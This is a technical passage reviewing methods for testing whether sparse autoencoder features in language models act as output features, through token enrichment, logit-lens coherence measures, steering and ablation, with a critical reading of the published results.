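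*Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* instead uses ranks, in a method called token set enrichment analysis. The method comes from genetics, where researchers use it to test whether a known set of genes is unusually active in, say, diseased tissue. The analyst first collects sets of tokens to test. For each feature and set, the analyst sorts the vocabulary by score and goes down the list, raising a running total at each token in the set and lowering it at each token outside. In the simplest version, the steps are sized so that the total ends at zero, and the enrichment score is the total's value at its furthest point from zero. The analyst then plots the enrichment scores of all features, picks out the features with the highest, and checks each one by comparing the distributions of token scores inside and outside the set.

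For example, suppose a feature ranks a six-token vocabulary in the order "going", "eating", "having", "of", "Viking", "table". If the set contains the three verbs, the total rises by a third at each verb and falls by a third at each other token. It reaches 1 after "having", the highest possible score. If someone wrongly adds "Viking" to the set, the total rises by a quarter at each member and peaks at 0.75, so the bad label lowers the score even though the feature is the same.

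The post built its verb sets with an automatic part-of-speech tagger, which was designed for words in sentences, not isolated tokens. Feature 5382 had the highest enrichment score, for verbs ending in "-ing", but some tokens in that set had very low scores. These were tokens such as " Viking", "Ring" and "String", which the tagger had labelled as verbs, so the feature separated the verbs better than the set did.

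Overlapping sets cause a different error, which is to count one result as two. Feature 18006 was enriched for both past participles and past-tense verbs, but these are largely the same result, because many English verbs, such as "pledged", have the same form for both. Separating them would require testing only words that differ, such as "began" and "begun" or "saw" and "seen", which the post didn't do.

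Sets based on spelling are more reliable because a program can check exactly which tokens belong. The post tested sets for a leading space (33,135 tokens), an initial capital (16,777), all capitals (2,775), digits only (1,691) and punctuation (529). These sets confirmed that partition features divide the vocabulary by spaces and capitals. The all-capitals set also identified feature 89, whose top tokens show only part of what it promotes.

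The post plotted each feature's enrichment for the 300 most common boys' names against its enrichment for the 300 most common girls' names. Some features scored high on both and seem to promote names in general. More features were specific to girls' names than to boys'. Feature 18206 was the clearest example for girls. It also promoted " Nicole", " Louise" and " Lynn", which are missing from the list of 300, so a list that included them would have given it a higher score. Feature 2896, which raises "Mr" and lowers words associated with women, was enriched for boys' names, but common boys' names were not its top tokens. It often fired on punctuation after "he" or "his", so "boys' name feature" would be too narrow a label.

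The method's main limit is that it finds only categories someone has thought to test. The post also restricted its plots to the 5,000 features with the highest skew, so it would mostly miss features that suppress a category. It didn't calculate significance levels either. Testing five sets on 5,000 features makes 25,000 tests, and about 1,250 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The features with the highest scores are worth a closer look, but we can learn little from the number of high scores about how many features promote a category.

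### Searching for coherent lists

Liu and Deng check whether a feature's top tokens resemble each other, without proposing categories in advance. They began with 23 possible measures and kept three that overlapped only moderately.

Spelling similarity compares all pairs among the top ten tokens. For each pair it takes the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one token into the other, divides by the length of the longer token, and subtracts the result from 1. "Hair" and "hairs" differ by one edit and the longer word has five letters, so their similarity is 0.8. "Dog" and "puppy" have a similarity of 0. Cosine similarity, the average cosine between the embeddings of the top ten tokens, can catch such related words with different spellings. The last measure is the entropy of a softmax over the 100 highest scores,

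H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

H is 0 if one token has all the weight and ln 100, or about 4.6, if all 100 tokens have equal weight. Exponentiating H gives roughly the number of tokens that share the weight.

Each measure's distribution has a single peak, with no gap between coherent and incoherent features, so there is no natural cutoff. For each model, Liu and Deng set each measure's cutoff at its median in one layer about two-thirds of the way through, then applied the same cutoffs to all other layers. They count a feature as "semantic" if it passes all three tests. On average across layers, 24.0% of features passed all three in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B.

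These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs, so they don't show how common output features are. By construction, half the features in the chosen layer pass each test, as would half the vectors in a random dictionary calibrated on itself. With each cutoff at the 25th percentile of strictness, about 50% of Gemma-2 features pass, and at the 75th percentile about 10% do.

The same percentile also gives different cutoffs in different models. The entropy cutoff is 0.55 in Gemma-2-9B and 2.91 in Llama-3.1-8B, which corresponds to fewer than 2 tokens sharing the weight in Gemma and about 18 in Llama. The cosine cutoffs are 0.33 in Gemma and 0.09 in Llama. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) estimated how similar two unrelated tokens' embeddings can be in each model by taking the mean cosine over all pairs plus two standard deviations, which gave 0.40 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.055 for Llama-3.1-8B.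 Gemma's cosine cutoff is below Guha's estimate, so passing the cosine test alone is weak evidence that a Gemma feature's tokens are related.

Liu and Deng checked their classification with the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They gave it only a feature's top five tokens and asked whether the tokens shared one coherent meaning. Its answers agreed well with the classification, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In Gemma-2-9B, the two agreed on 91% of features where chance would give 50%, so kappa was (0.91 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.82.

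However, the sample left out features that passed only one or two of the three tests. These are the hardest to classify, so agreement over a whole dictionary would probably be lower. The judge also saw only the tokens, so its answers are evidence that the lists are coherent, but not that the features affect the output. Liu and Deng test that effect by deleting features.

The classification can also undercount or overcount output features. It uses only the highest scores, so it misses suppression features, and it can miss partition features, whose top ten tokens may have nothing in common except a leading space. It can overcount by including features that represent words the model has just read.

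The cutoffs do support comparisons between layers of the same model. When Liu and Deng moved them anywhere between the 25th and 75th percentiles, the ranking of layers by write-side pass rate hardly changed, and its rank correlation with the original was always at least 0.95. Coherent lists are therefore common in the same layers whether the definition is strict or lenient.

### Where in the network coherent lists appear

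In both Gemma-2 models, the share of features with coherent write-side lists is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. Llama-3.1-8B has no early peak. Its coherent write-side lists become common only after coherent read-side lists have disappeared, and around layer 11 fewer than 1% of features have a coherent list of either kind.

The rise at the end fits results from other methods. Prediction neurons also become common in the second half of GPT-2 Medium, and the output scores that Arad and colleagues measured by amplifying features are high mainly in later layers. Language-specific features follow a related pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) searched about two million SAE features of Llama-3.2-1B for features that fire mainly on one of 15 languages,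 and found 540. In shallow layers, the direct projections of these features tended to show generic tokens, often English or mixed, but in deeper layers they increasingly showed tokens of the language on which the feature fires. So a feature chosen entirely for its input can also look like an output feature if it is in a deep enough layer.

A quarter or more of the features in Gemma-2's first layers are identified as output features, but it seems unlikely that so many already determine the next word. The most plausible cause of this high share is that Gemma-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding (tied weights), while Llama-3.1-8B uses separate matrices.

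### How tied weights make input features look like output features

In early layers, the residual stream still consists largely of the current token's embedding. An SAE trained to reconstruct it will learn features for common tokens, with write vectors close to those tokens' embeddings. Suppose that a feature fires on "hair" and its write vector d equals the embedding e_hair. The direct projection then gives token t the score

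u_t · d = u_t · e_hair

With tied weights, u_t is the same vector as e_t, apart from any gains folded in from the final normalisation. The score of "hair" is then the squared length of its embedding, which is usually large. "Hair" and "hairs" score high too, because their embeddings are similar. The resulting list is short and coherent, and its words are spelled similarly, so it passes all three of Liu and Deng's tests. But it only shows that the latest input word is "hair", and the next word is more likely to be "is" or "was".

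With separate matrices, the result depends on how a token's input and output vectors relate. Guha compared them in several untied models and found them largely orthogonal. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.012 between the two vectors of the same token in an untied version of OLMo-1B. In such a model, a feature that writes e_hair scores near zero for "hair", and the word doesn't appear in its list. This matches the nearly empty early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. An empty list in those layers doesn't prove that a feature has no influence on the output, since later layers can still read what it writes.

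In Gemma-2, the SAEs also contribute to the resemblance between the read-side and write-side lists. Liu and Deng measured an average cosine of about 0.8 between the encoder and decoder vectors of features in Gemma-2-9B, dropping to about 0.55 in early layers. The values for Llama-3.1-8B were much lower. Multiplying similar vectors by the same token matrix gives similar lists, and Gemma-2's read-side lists do follow the same U shape.

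Lopardo and colleagues found that a tied matrix is mostly an unembedding, so tying probably does little to make direct projection less accurate in late layers. They compared a tied OLMo-1B with the untied version and fitted a linear map between the matrices, since separately trained models use different coordinates. After the mapping, the tied matrix had an average cosine of 0.72 with the untied model's output matrix and 0.53 with its input matrix. A comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia gave 0.64 and 0.51.

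The reason is that about 70% of the gradient signal that changed the shared matrix during the first 1,000 training steps came from its output role. When Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the gradients from the input role by five, the matrix became slightly more like an input matrix (from 0.216 to 0.222) and slightly less like an output matrix (from 0.384 to 0.369), as their explanation predicts, though each setting had only one training run.

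Direct projection of write vectors should therefore work about as well in late layers with a tied matrix as with a separate unembedding. In early layers, tying makes it harder to distinguish a record of the input from a prediction, because the model represents input tokens with vectors that training has shaped mainly for predicting output tokens.

No experiment has yet isolated tying as the cause of the U shape. Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 also differ in their training data, and their SAEs came from different projects, with 16,384 features per layer for Gemma-2-9B and 32,768 for Llama-3.1-8B. Training identical SAEs on the tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B would be a better test, although those two models were also trained on somewhat different data.

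Apparent output features call for the most caution in the early layers of tied models, which use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. GPT-2 and Gemma-2, which interpretability researchers often study, are tied, as are the Qwen3 models up to 4 billion parameters. Larger models usually have separate matrices, including the bigger Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2. A simple check in a tied model is to compare the tokens that activate a feature with the tokens it seems to promote. If the two sets match, the list of promoted tokens alone is weak evidence of an output feature, and amplifying the feature is a better test.

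## Testing a feature by amplifying it

Amplifying a feature tests whether it promotes the tokens that direct projection predicts. In this method, called steering, a researcher adds more of the feature's write vector to the residual stream while the model runs, then checks how the next-token probabilities or the generated text change. Unlike projection, steering measures the total effect of the added vector, including its effect through later layers. However, the effect of an amplified feature doesn't show how much the model relies on that feature in ordinary text.

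### The steering formula

Let h be the residual vector at the feature's layer and ŵ the feature's write vector, scaled to length 1. Steering with strength c gives

h_steered = h + c·ŵ

A positive c amplifies the feature and a negative c pushes the other way. With a sparse autoencoder, a researcher can instead fix the feature's activation at a chosen value α, which is called clamping. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, encode the vector x, change feature i's activation from a_i to α, decode the result, and add back the part of x that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Since the decoder is linear, the other features cancel out:

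x_steered = x + (α − a_i)·w_i

Clamping therefore also adds the write vector, but the amount depends on how active the feature already is. With α = 100, clamping adds 100 times the write vector if the feature is inactive and 60 times the write vector if its activation is already 40. Arad and colleagues' formula doesn't add the SAE's reconstruction error back, so some of the change they measure may come from losing that error and not from the feature.

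The strength c has no natural unit. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, multiplies a chosen factor by the feature's largest recorded activation. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) sets the scale by the typical length of the residual vector, which is about 1,577 in its Qwen3-1.7B layer, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. A strength of 10 is therefore a substantial change in Llama but a tiny one in Qwen.

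The same strength can also have different effects within one text. In Qwen, the average length of h falls from 1,577 over the prompt to about 840 over the generated tokens. If ŵ is perpendicular to h, a strength of 1,000 lengthens a typical prompt vector by 18% and a typical generated-token vector by 55%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoid this problem by adjusting the strength until the next-token distribution reaches a fixed KL divergence from the unsteered one. This makes the effects of different features easier to compare, but it hides differences in the strength each feature needed.

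Researchers also choose where in the text to steer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen add the vector at every position, including those in the prompt, while Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add it only during generation. Steering the prompt also changes how the model represents the prompt, so the two methods test slightly different things.

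### Why strong steering ruins the text

Suppose that later layers leave the added vector alone. RMSNorm rescales the final vector to a fixed length, so as c grows, the contribution of everything else shrinks. With n dimensions, the normalised vector approaches √n·ŵ and the logits approach

√n · W_U ŵ

The prompt no longer appears in this expression, so at every position the model predicts from the feature's direct projection alone. Arad and colleagues saw roughly this when they amplified the "hair" feature from layer 22 of Gemma-2 too much and the model wrote "hair" over and over.

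Text usually gets worse well before that point. Wu and colleagues found that for every steering method they tested, a larger factor made the responses less relevant to the user's instruction. As the factor increased, the target concept generally became more common in the text when they steered later layers, but it became more common and then less common when they steered earlier ones. A test at a single strength can therefore miss a working feature because the strength is too low or too high.

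### The output score

Arad and colleagues turned amplification into a score that a program can compute for any SAE feature. They take the 20 highest tokens in the feature's direct projection and run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They then run it again with the feature amplified by a factor of 10, which means adding 10 times the activation of the prompt's most active feature. In each run they find the most probable of the 20 tokens. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

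P = (1 − r/V)·p

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

On a neutral prompt the unsteered term is close to zero, so one steered pass per feature is enough. Each pass takes about six seconds on one A40 graphics card. At that rate, a layer with 16,384 features would take about 27 hours, far longer than direct projection.

The rank weighting has little effect on the output score. If a token has rank r and probability p, then r tokens have a probability of at least p, so r·p can't exceed 1. The weighting therefore lowers P by at most 1/V, which is about 0.000004 for Gemma-2's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens. In practice, the output score is the rise in probability of the highest-ranked token on the list.

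This score favours narrow features. A feature that puts nearly all the probability on one listed token scores close to 1. A feature that spreads all the probability evenly over its 20 listed tokens scores only 0.05, even though every prediction then comes from its list. A low score is therefore weak evidence against a feature that promotes a category.

The matching input score measures how well the same list of 20 projected tokens describes what activates the feature. Arad and colleagues take 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and note the token in each where the activation peaks. The input score is the share of these peak tokens that are also in the list.

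### Scores by depth

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Between these ranges, both scores were low. The high input scores in early layers are probably due in part to Gemma-2's tied weights.

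Output scores rise in late layers partly because of arithmetic. A vector added near the end passes through few layers, so adding it strongly enough should raise the 20 highest tokens in its projection, even if the vector is random. The score is still informative in late layers, because softmax concentrates the probability when a few tokens stand far above the rest. Comparing it with scores for random vectors would show how much of it is specific to features.

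The "hair" feature fits the late pattern, with an input score of 0, and the "primary" feature fits the early one, with an input score of 0.82. At low strength, neither changed the model's continuation of "She saw a", which was about a woman in the distance. With the "primary" feature at medium strength, the model wrote a sentence about a teacher, and Arad and colleagues count this as no steering effect. One sentence isn't enough to tell whether the teacher came from the feature, but an output score near zero doesn't rule it out, because it only means that the listed tokens stayed improbable.

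A few features have both high input scores and high output scores. One in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has spellings of "contact" at the top of its list of projected tokens, but amplifying it produced text about "the lenses of the lenses". Its output score is 0.215 because "lenses" is also among the 20 tokens on the list. The model seems to be continuing the phrase "contact lenses", so "say contact" would be the wrong label despite the fairly high score. Arad and colleagues found more generally that features with high input scores tended to produce tokens that often occur with their top projected token, whatever their output score.

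### Choosing and grading by the same tokens

To test whether the output score identifies useful features, Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 neutral openings, such as "The news mentioned", and generated up to 20 tokens from each. They counted how often the feature's 20 listed tokens appeared in each text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Random subsets of the same size did no better than the full set. Depth explains part of the gain, since late-layer features averaged about 0.8 without any filtering by score.

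This experiment selects features by how much they raise certain tokens, then grades them by counting the same tokens. It shows that an effect on one opening carries over to other openings, longer text and other amplification strengths. But it can't show that a feature expresses the concept on its label, and a feature that works through tokens outside its list fails both selection and grading.

AxBench offers a more independent test. Its Concept500 dataset pairs 500 concepts per layer with SAE features. For each concept, the experimenter steers the model while it answers ten instructions, picks the best strength on five of them and grades the answers to the other five. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), relates to the instruction (I) and reads as fluent text (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

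3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and an answer with a zero on any measure gets 0. An answer that repeats "hair" over and over therefore gets 0, however well it includes the concept.

The table gives the results for SAE features in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B.

| Features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, original AxBench figures | 0.191 | 0.140 |
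| All, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement by comparing their best filtered scores with the original figures. The filtered scores are 2.9 times the original at layer 20 and 3.4 times at layer 31. But their own rerun without a filter already scored 1.5 and 2.8 times the original figures. Compared with that rerun, filtering multiplied the score by only 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, so most of the claimed gain at layer 31 came from the change of set-up.

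The rerun used different instructions, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and averaged the scores in a different order. Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of C, I and F for each answer and then average over answers, while Arad and colleagues average C, I and F over the answers first. Suppose one answer scores (2, 0, 2) and another (0, 2, 2). The original order gives an overall score of 0, because each answer's harmonic mean is 0. Averaging first gives (1, 1, 2) and an overall score of 1.2, although neither answer both included the concept and followed the instruction. Averaging first can never give a lower score, so it must account for some of the difference, though nobody has measured how much.

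The same problem affects comparisons with other methods. The filtered features beat ReFT-r1, which learns a steering direction from labelled examples, by 0.470 to 0.401 at layer 31, and reached 87% of its score at layer 20. (The 90.7% that Arad and colleagues report for layer 20 is the ratio to LoRA, a fine-tuning method.) But the scores for ReFT-r1 and LoRA come from the original set-up and cover all 500 concepts, including those whose features the filter removes. The filter doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards one of those concepts. Asking the model to include the concept scored above 1.07 at both layers.

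### What the separate judge does and doesn't settle

The AxBench judge receives the concept's description and the generated text, but not the list of projected tokens, so a feature gets no credit just for producing listed tokens. This removes the most obvious circularity, but some overlap between the description and the token list remains because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the descriptions tend to be about particular tokens. If a feature's description is about the word "hair", for example, it contains nearly the same information as the token list.

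A bigger limitation is that the descriptions come from text that activates the features, so AxBench tests whether a feature's effect on the output matches its description. A feature with a strong and consistent effect on something else gets a low score. The judge also makes mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it gave a concept score of 0 to several answers that matched the target concept, sometimes exactly.

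Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that bad labels explain much of the poor performance of SAEs on AxBench. They labelled features in Gemma-2-9B by matching activations with the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". With labels from several of the forums, steering with the features scored about as well as AxBench reported for LoRA. They used the output score as one step in choosing features, but leaving that step out lowered performance only modestly. However, prompting also scored higher with these labels than in the original benchmark, so the concepts may have been easier.

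*From Input to Output* (2026) reports a less favourable result for the output score. It used the 500 concepts for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and plotted the steering score against the share of features kept. Selecting features with a language model that judged each one from descriptions of both its inputs and its outputs gave 30.5% more area under this curve than selecting by output score, and 23.2% more than no selection. This implies that selecting by output score did about 6% worse than no selection. The output score is a useful test of one specific prediction, but it is not a dependable way to choose features for steering in every model and layer.

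### Selecting by change in confidence

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, select features without using projected tokens. They measure how sharply the model's prediction is concentrated on its k most probable tokens:

C_k(p) = −(1/k) Σ ln p_j

The test amplifies a feature by a factor of 10 on the prompt "From my experience," and measures the change in C_k. It then selects features that cause large changes in either direction. With k = 1, C_k is the negative natural log of the top token's probability, so a lower value means higher confidence. If that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, C_k falls from 1.61 to 0.22, a change of −1.39.

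This measure avoids circularity and can identify features whose projected tokens are unreadable, but it doesn't show which tokens a feature promotes. If amplification replaces a top token of probability 0.2 with a different token of probability 0.2, the measured change is zero even though the model's prediction has changed. A direction that merely disrupts the model can also score high. The measure can therefore find features with large effects, but confirming that they are output features requires another test.

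Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models and steered with 100 features from each. They report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score. Their table of mean steering scores gives smaller gains:

| Model | No selection | Output score | Change in confidence | Gain over output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 | 41% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 | 37% |
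| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 | 13% |

Averaging the percentage gains for individual SAEs could give a higher figure than comparing these means, but either way the advantage is small in the largest model. The selection procedure probably inflates the advantage too. Wang and colleagues formed several subsets of features for each SAE, measured how well each subset steered, and kept the best. The subsets chosen by output score had to be the same size, but some of the winning subsets will have won by luck. A fair test would use one set of concepts to choose the subset and another to score it.

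### Steering grids

A feature's label may fit the model's output at one steering strength but not at others. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore test three kinds of intervention, each at a range of strengths: steering one feature, steering several features together, and steering along random directions that disturb the residual stream by the same amount.

One Qwen3-1.7B feature activates on text where the model denies having feelings or thoughts, so its label is "AI self-disclaimer". Another has a label about humans creating art. The table shows how often the model wrote a disclaimer when steered with the disclaimer feature, and how often it used philosophical words when steered with the art feature.

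| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Philosophical words | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |

The art feature behaves as expected for a feature that promotes philosophical words, except that these words become slightly less common at the highest setting. The disclaimer feature doesn't behave as its label suggests, because disclaimers become rarer whether the feature is increased or decreased. At +500, the model instead describes itself as deep in contemplation. The label describes the text that activates the feature, but not the text that amplifying it produces.

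The evidence from Qwen is messy because only 12 of the 96 texts at +500 were free of heavy repetition. The evidence from a feature in Gemma-2-2B is cleaner. At a strength of −200, the share of texts with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%, while the vocabulary stayed almost as varied as without steering. Such switches in style may be rare or hard to detect. A screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent case, largely because the text had already broken down at the strengths where its style changed.

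The random directions show whether an effect depends on the feature or only on the size of the push. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified three Gemma features together, 58.3% of the answers to unrelated requests, such as one for a tomato soup recipe, broke down. Random pushes of the same size broke only 1.7%, so the damage came from the particular directions.

Random directions can also degrade the text. In Qwen, at one carefully matched strength, steering with random directions reduced the variety of words by about a third, as much as steering with a single feature did. When the researchers suppressed groups of three unrelated SAE features in Qwen, 8.3% to 54.2% of the texts broke down, depending on the group. SAE features may disturb a model more than random vectors do, so a claim about one feature also needs a comparison with other features from the same layer.

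### Labels based on outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use outputs to write better feature labels. Their VocabProj method gives a language model the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens from the feature's direct projection and asks for a description. Their TokenChange method instead gives it the tokens whose logits change most when the feature is amplified, averaged over all positions in 32 random passages of 32 tokens each. VocabProj takes less compute, but TokenChange also picks up effects that pass through later layers. They compared both with the usual labels, which are based on text that activates the feature.

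In their output test, a judge model matches a label to one of three sets of generated text. Each set held 12 short texts, generated from three open-ended prompts at four strengths. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time. For SAE features in Gemma-2's residual stream, the judge chose correctly for 49.2% of labels from activating text, 56.5% from VocabProj and 54.9% from TokenChange. The output-based labels did better, but the judge still chose wrongly for more than two in five of them. The test is also fairly lenient, because the judge can match a vague label correctly if the other two sets are about unrelated subjects.

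Combining all three sources did better than any single one on both the input test and the output test, by 6 to 10 percentage points in Gemma-2. One exception was in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where a more elaborate method remained the best on the input test. That method writes several labels from activating text and keeps the one that best predicts activations. Of the ways to combine the sources, giving the raw evidence to one model generally worked better on the input test, and joining the finished descriptions end to end worked best on the output test.

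A manual comparison suggests why combining the methods helps. Among 100 Gemma-2 features whose labels passed both tests, the labels from activating text and from VocabProj were similar for 41. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23 the projected tokens expressed a broader concept. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. VocabProj did worse in early layers, where projections are less reliable. Neither output method can easily describe a feature that isn't naturally expressed in words, such as one that tracks position in the text.

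A feature whose label predicts its activations well may not steer well. Jedryszek and Crook found a correlation of only 0.06 between these two qualities in a standard SAE for the small model Pythia-70M. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares scores computed from activations with the effect of steering slightly forward and backward along each direction. For the directions with the highest scores, the score was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect, and the two had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting.

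### A procedure for amplification tests

These results suggest the following procedure for testing a suspected output feature.

1. Write down the prediction before steering: which tokens or category of tokens should become more likely, and on which prompts. For a category, measure the total probability of its members, since the output score counts only one token.

2. Use several prompts, including some where the predicted tokens would be out of place. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effect of steering can vary with the input and the wording of the prompt, and sometimes goes against the intended direction.

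3. Try strengths from barely noticeable to clearly destructive, and report them relative to the length of the residual vector or the feature's usual activation. If the test needs one best strength, choose it on different prompts from those used for the final score.

4. Steer in both directions. In a toy model described in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a learned feature pointed the opposite way from the true one. Steering it with a positive sign pushed the output below zero, where the model's ReLU cut it off, so the measured effect was exactly 0.

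5. Repeat the test with random directions of the same length and with other SAE features from the same layer. If the prediction came from a projection, give each control its own list of top projected tokens, because any strong push near the end of the model tends to raise the tokens at the top of its own list.

6. Measure fluency at every strength. Common checks look for very short texts or a word repeated many times in a row, so they catch "school school school" but miss a model that repeats whole phrases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings where such checks flagged no texts at all although the variety of words had fallen to about a third of normal. They recommend comparing the share of distinct words with that in unsteered answers to the same prompts. Perplexity, which Arad and colleagues used, is not enough by itself, because a language model finds repeated phrases easy to predict.

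The feature passes if the predicted tokens become more likely on most prompts while the text is still fluent, and if their probability rises more than that of the controls' tokens. If it rises only after the text stops being fluent, the test has mostly confirmed the projection's arithmetic.

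## Testing a feature by removing it

Removing a feature, or ablating it, tests whether the model was using it on a particular piece of text. Amplifying the feature can't show this, because a model may respond strongly to a large multiple of a "hair" vector even on text where the feature was inactive or where other components already made "hair" likely. To ablate a feature, researchers choose text on which it is active, remove its contribution from the residual stream, and measure how the model's predictions change for the tokens the feature is supposed to promote.

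### What to put in the feature's place

Ablating SAE feature i is a form of clamping. A researcher changes its activation from a_i to some reference value v and leaves everything else alone, including the SAE's reconstruction error:

x_ablated = x − (a_i − v)·w_i

A careless ablation removes the error along with the feature. If removing the error lowers the logit of "hair" by 0.4 and removing the feature lowers it by 0.3, the feature would appear to account for a drop of about 0.7.

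The three usual ablations differ only in v:

- Zero ablation sets v = 0, so it subtracts the whole contribution a_i·w_i.
- Mean ablation sets v to the feature's average activation over a reference set of texts.
- Resample ablation sets v to the feature's activation on another text, drawn at random.

Zero ablation assumes that zero means "absent", but zero is an arbitrary value for an attention head or a neuron, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, treats SAE features as an exception because their default value is zero.

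Mean ablation relies on the average activation being neutral, and whether it is depends on the reference set. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference set. Suppose every text in the set is about to name a year, and a year feature has an activation of 5 on all of them. Mean ablation then replaces 5 with 5 and has no effect, however much the model relies on the feature. If the reference set is instead general text, where the feature has an activation of 5 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest, the mean is 0.005 and mean ablation is nearly the same as zero ablation.

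Resample ablation uses only values that the feature actually takes, but the result depends on which value is drawn. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, took replacement values from 15 other prompts for each ablation. They found that results varied a lot between single replacements, though averaging them gave reasonable results. For a sparse feature, most values drawn from general text are zero, so the three methods nearly agree. They can disagree sharply for attention heads, whose outputs are rarely zero.

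Another option is to replace the component with the constant that harms the model least. This method, from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), makes it less likely that a component looks important only because its replacement value was strange.

### Ablating features with coherent token lists

Liu and Deng used zero ablation to compare features that have coherent token lists with incoherent partners whose write vectors had the same length to within 5%. Removing a coherent feature changed its top token's logit far more than removing its partner did. In Gemma-2-9B, the median change for coherent features rose from 0.8 at layer 20 to 7.1 at layer 40. For each coherent feature, Liu and Deng took the text that activates it most strongly in Neuronpedia, an online database of features, and cut the text off at the token where the activation peaks. They found suitable partners for 51 to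 99 of the 100 features they sampled per layer.

The comparison favours the coherent features in two ways. First, Liu and Deng measure both changes at the coherent feature's top token. If that feature promotes "hair", its partner counts as having an effect only if removing it also changes the model's output for "hair", which few unrelated features would do. A fairer test would also score each partner on its own top token. The experiment also measured the KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after the removal, which doesn't depend on any one token. The median was 0.02 to 0.38 for the coherent features and at most 0.005 for their partners, so the coherent features did have much larger effects overall.

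The coherent feature's second advantage is its activation. An ablation removes a_i·w_i, so its size depends on both the activation and the length of the write vector, but Liu and Deng matched only the length. The text was chosen to activate the coherent feature as strongly as possible, while its partner only had to be active. If their activations were 50 and 2, ablating the coherent feature would remove 25 times as much as ablating its partner. In Gemma, matching by length may have had no effect, because Cho and colleagues describe the decoder vectors of these SAEs as having unit length. Activation could therefore account for a good part of the gap in both the KL divergence and the logits.

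Liu and Deng recorded only the size of each change, so a rise in the top token's logit counts as much as the predicted fall. In late layers a fall is much more likely, because few layers remain that could reverse the direct effect. In layer 5 of Gemma, where the median change was 1.4, the sign is uncertain, and reporting it would have taken no extra work.

Strongly activating text is a reasonable place to look for a feature's effect, but a poor guide to its usual influence. If a feature adds 7 to a logit at an activation of 70, it adds only 0.5 at an activation of 5, assuming the same normalisation scale and no change in how later layers respond. The medians are therefore better read as close to these features' maximum effects than as their effects on ordinary text.

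### Are single-token features necessary?

Cho and colleagues ran a larger study that used ordinary text and measured signed changes. They picked features whose write vector is much closer to one token's embedding (the target) than to any other's. On 4,096 passages of web text, they removed each feature wherever it was active and averaged the change in the target's logit. They compared each feature with others from the same SAE whose average activation was within a factor of two of its own, measuring at the same positions and on the same target token. This controls for activation, but the study shares the problem that an unrelated feature would not be expected to affect the target much.

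The tests covered 208 layers from seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of them, removing single-token features lowered the target's logit significantly more than removing controls did. The weakest combination was Gemma-3-1B with Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, where 9 of 26 layers showed this effect.

A statistically significant drop can still be tiny, and in six of the seven combinations the median drop was between 0.002 and 0.027. In Gemma-2-9B the median was 0.0055, which lowers the target's odds relative to an unaffected token by about half a percent. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.37, which lowers those odds by about 31%. The study calls these features "causally necessary", but for most of them the results show only a detectable contribution, and the model would usually have predicted the same token without them.

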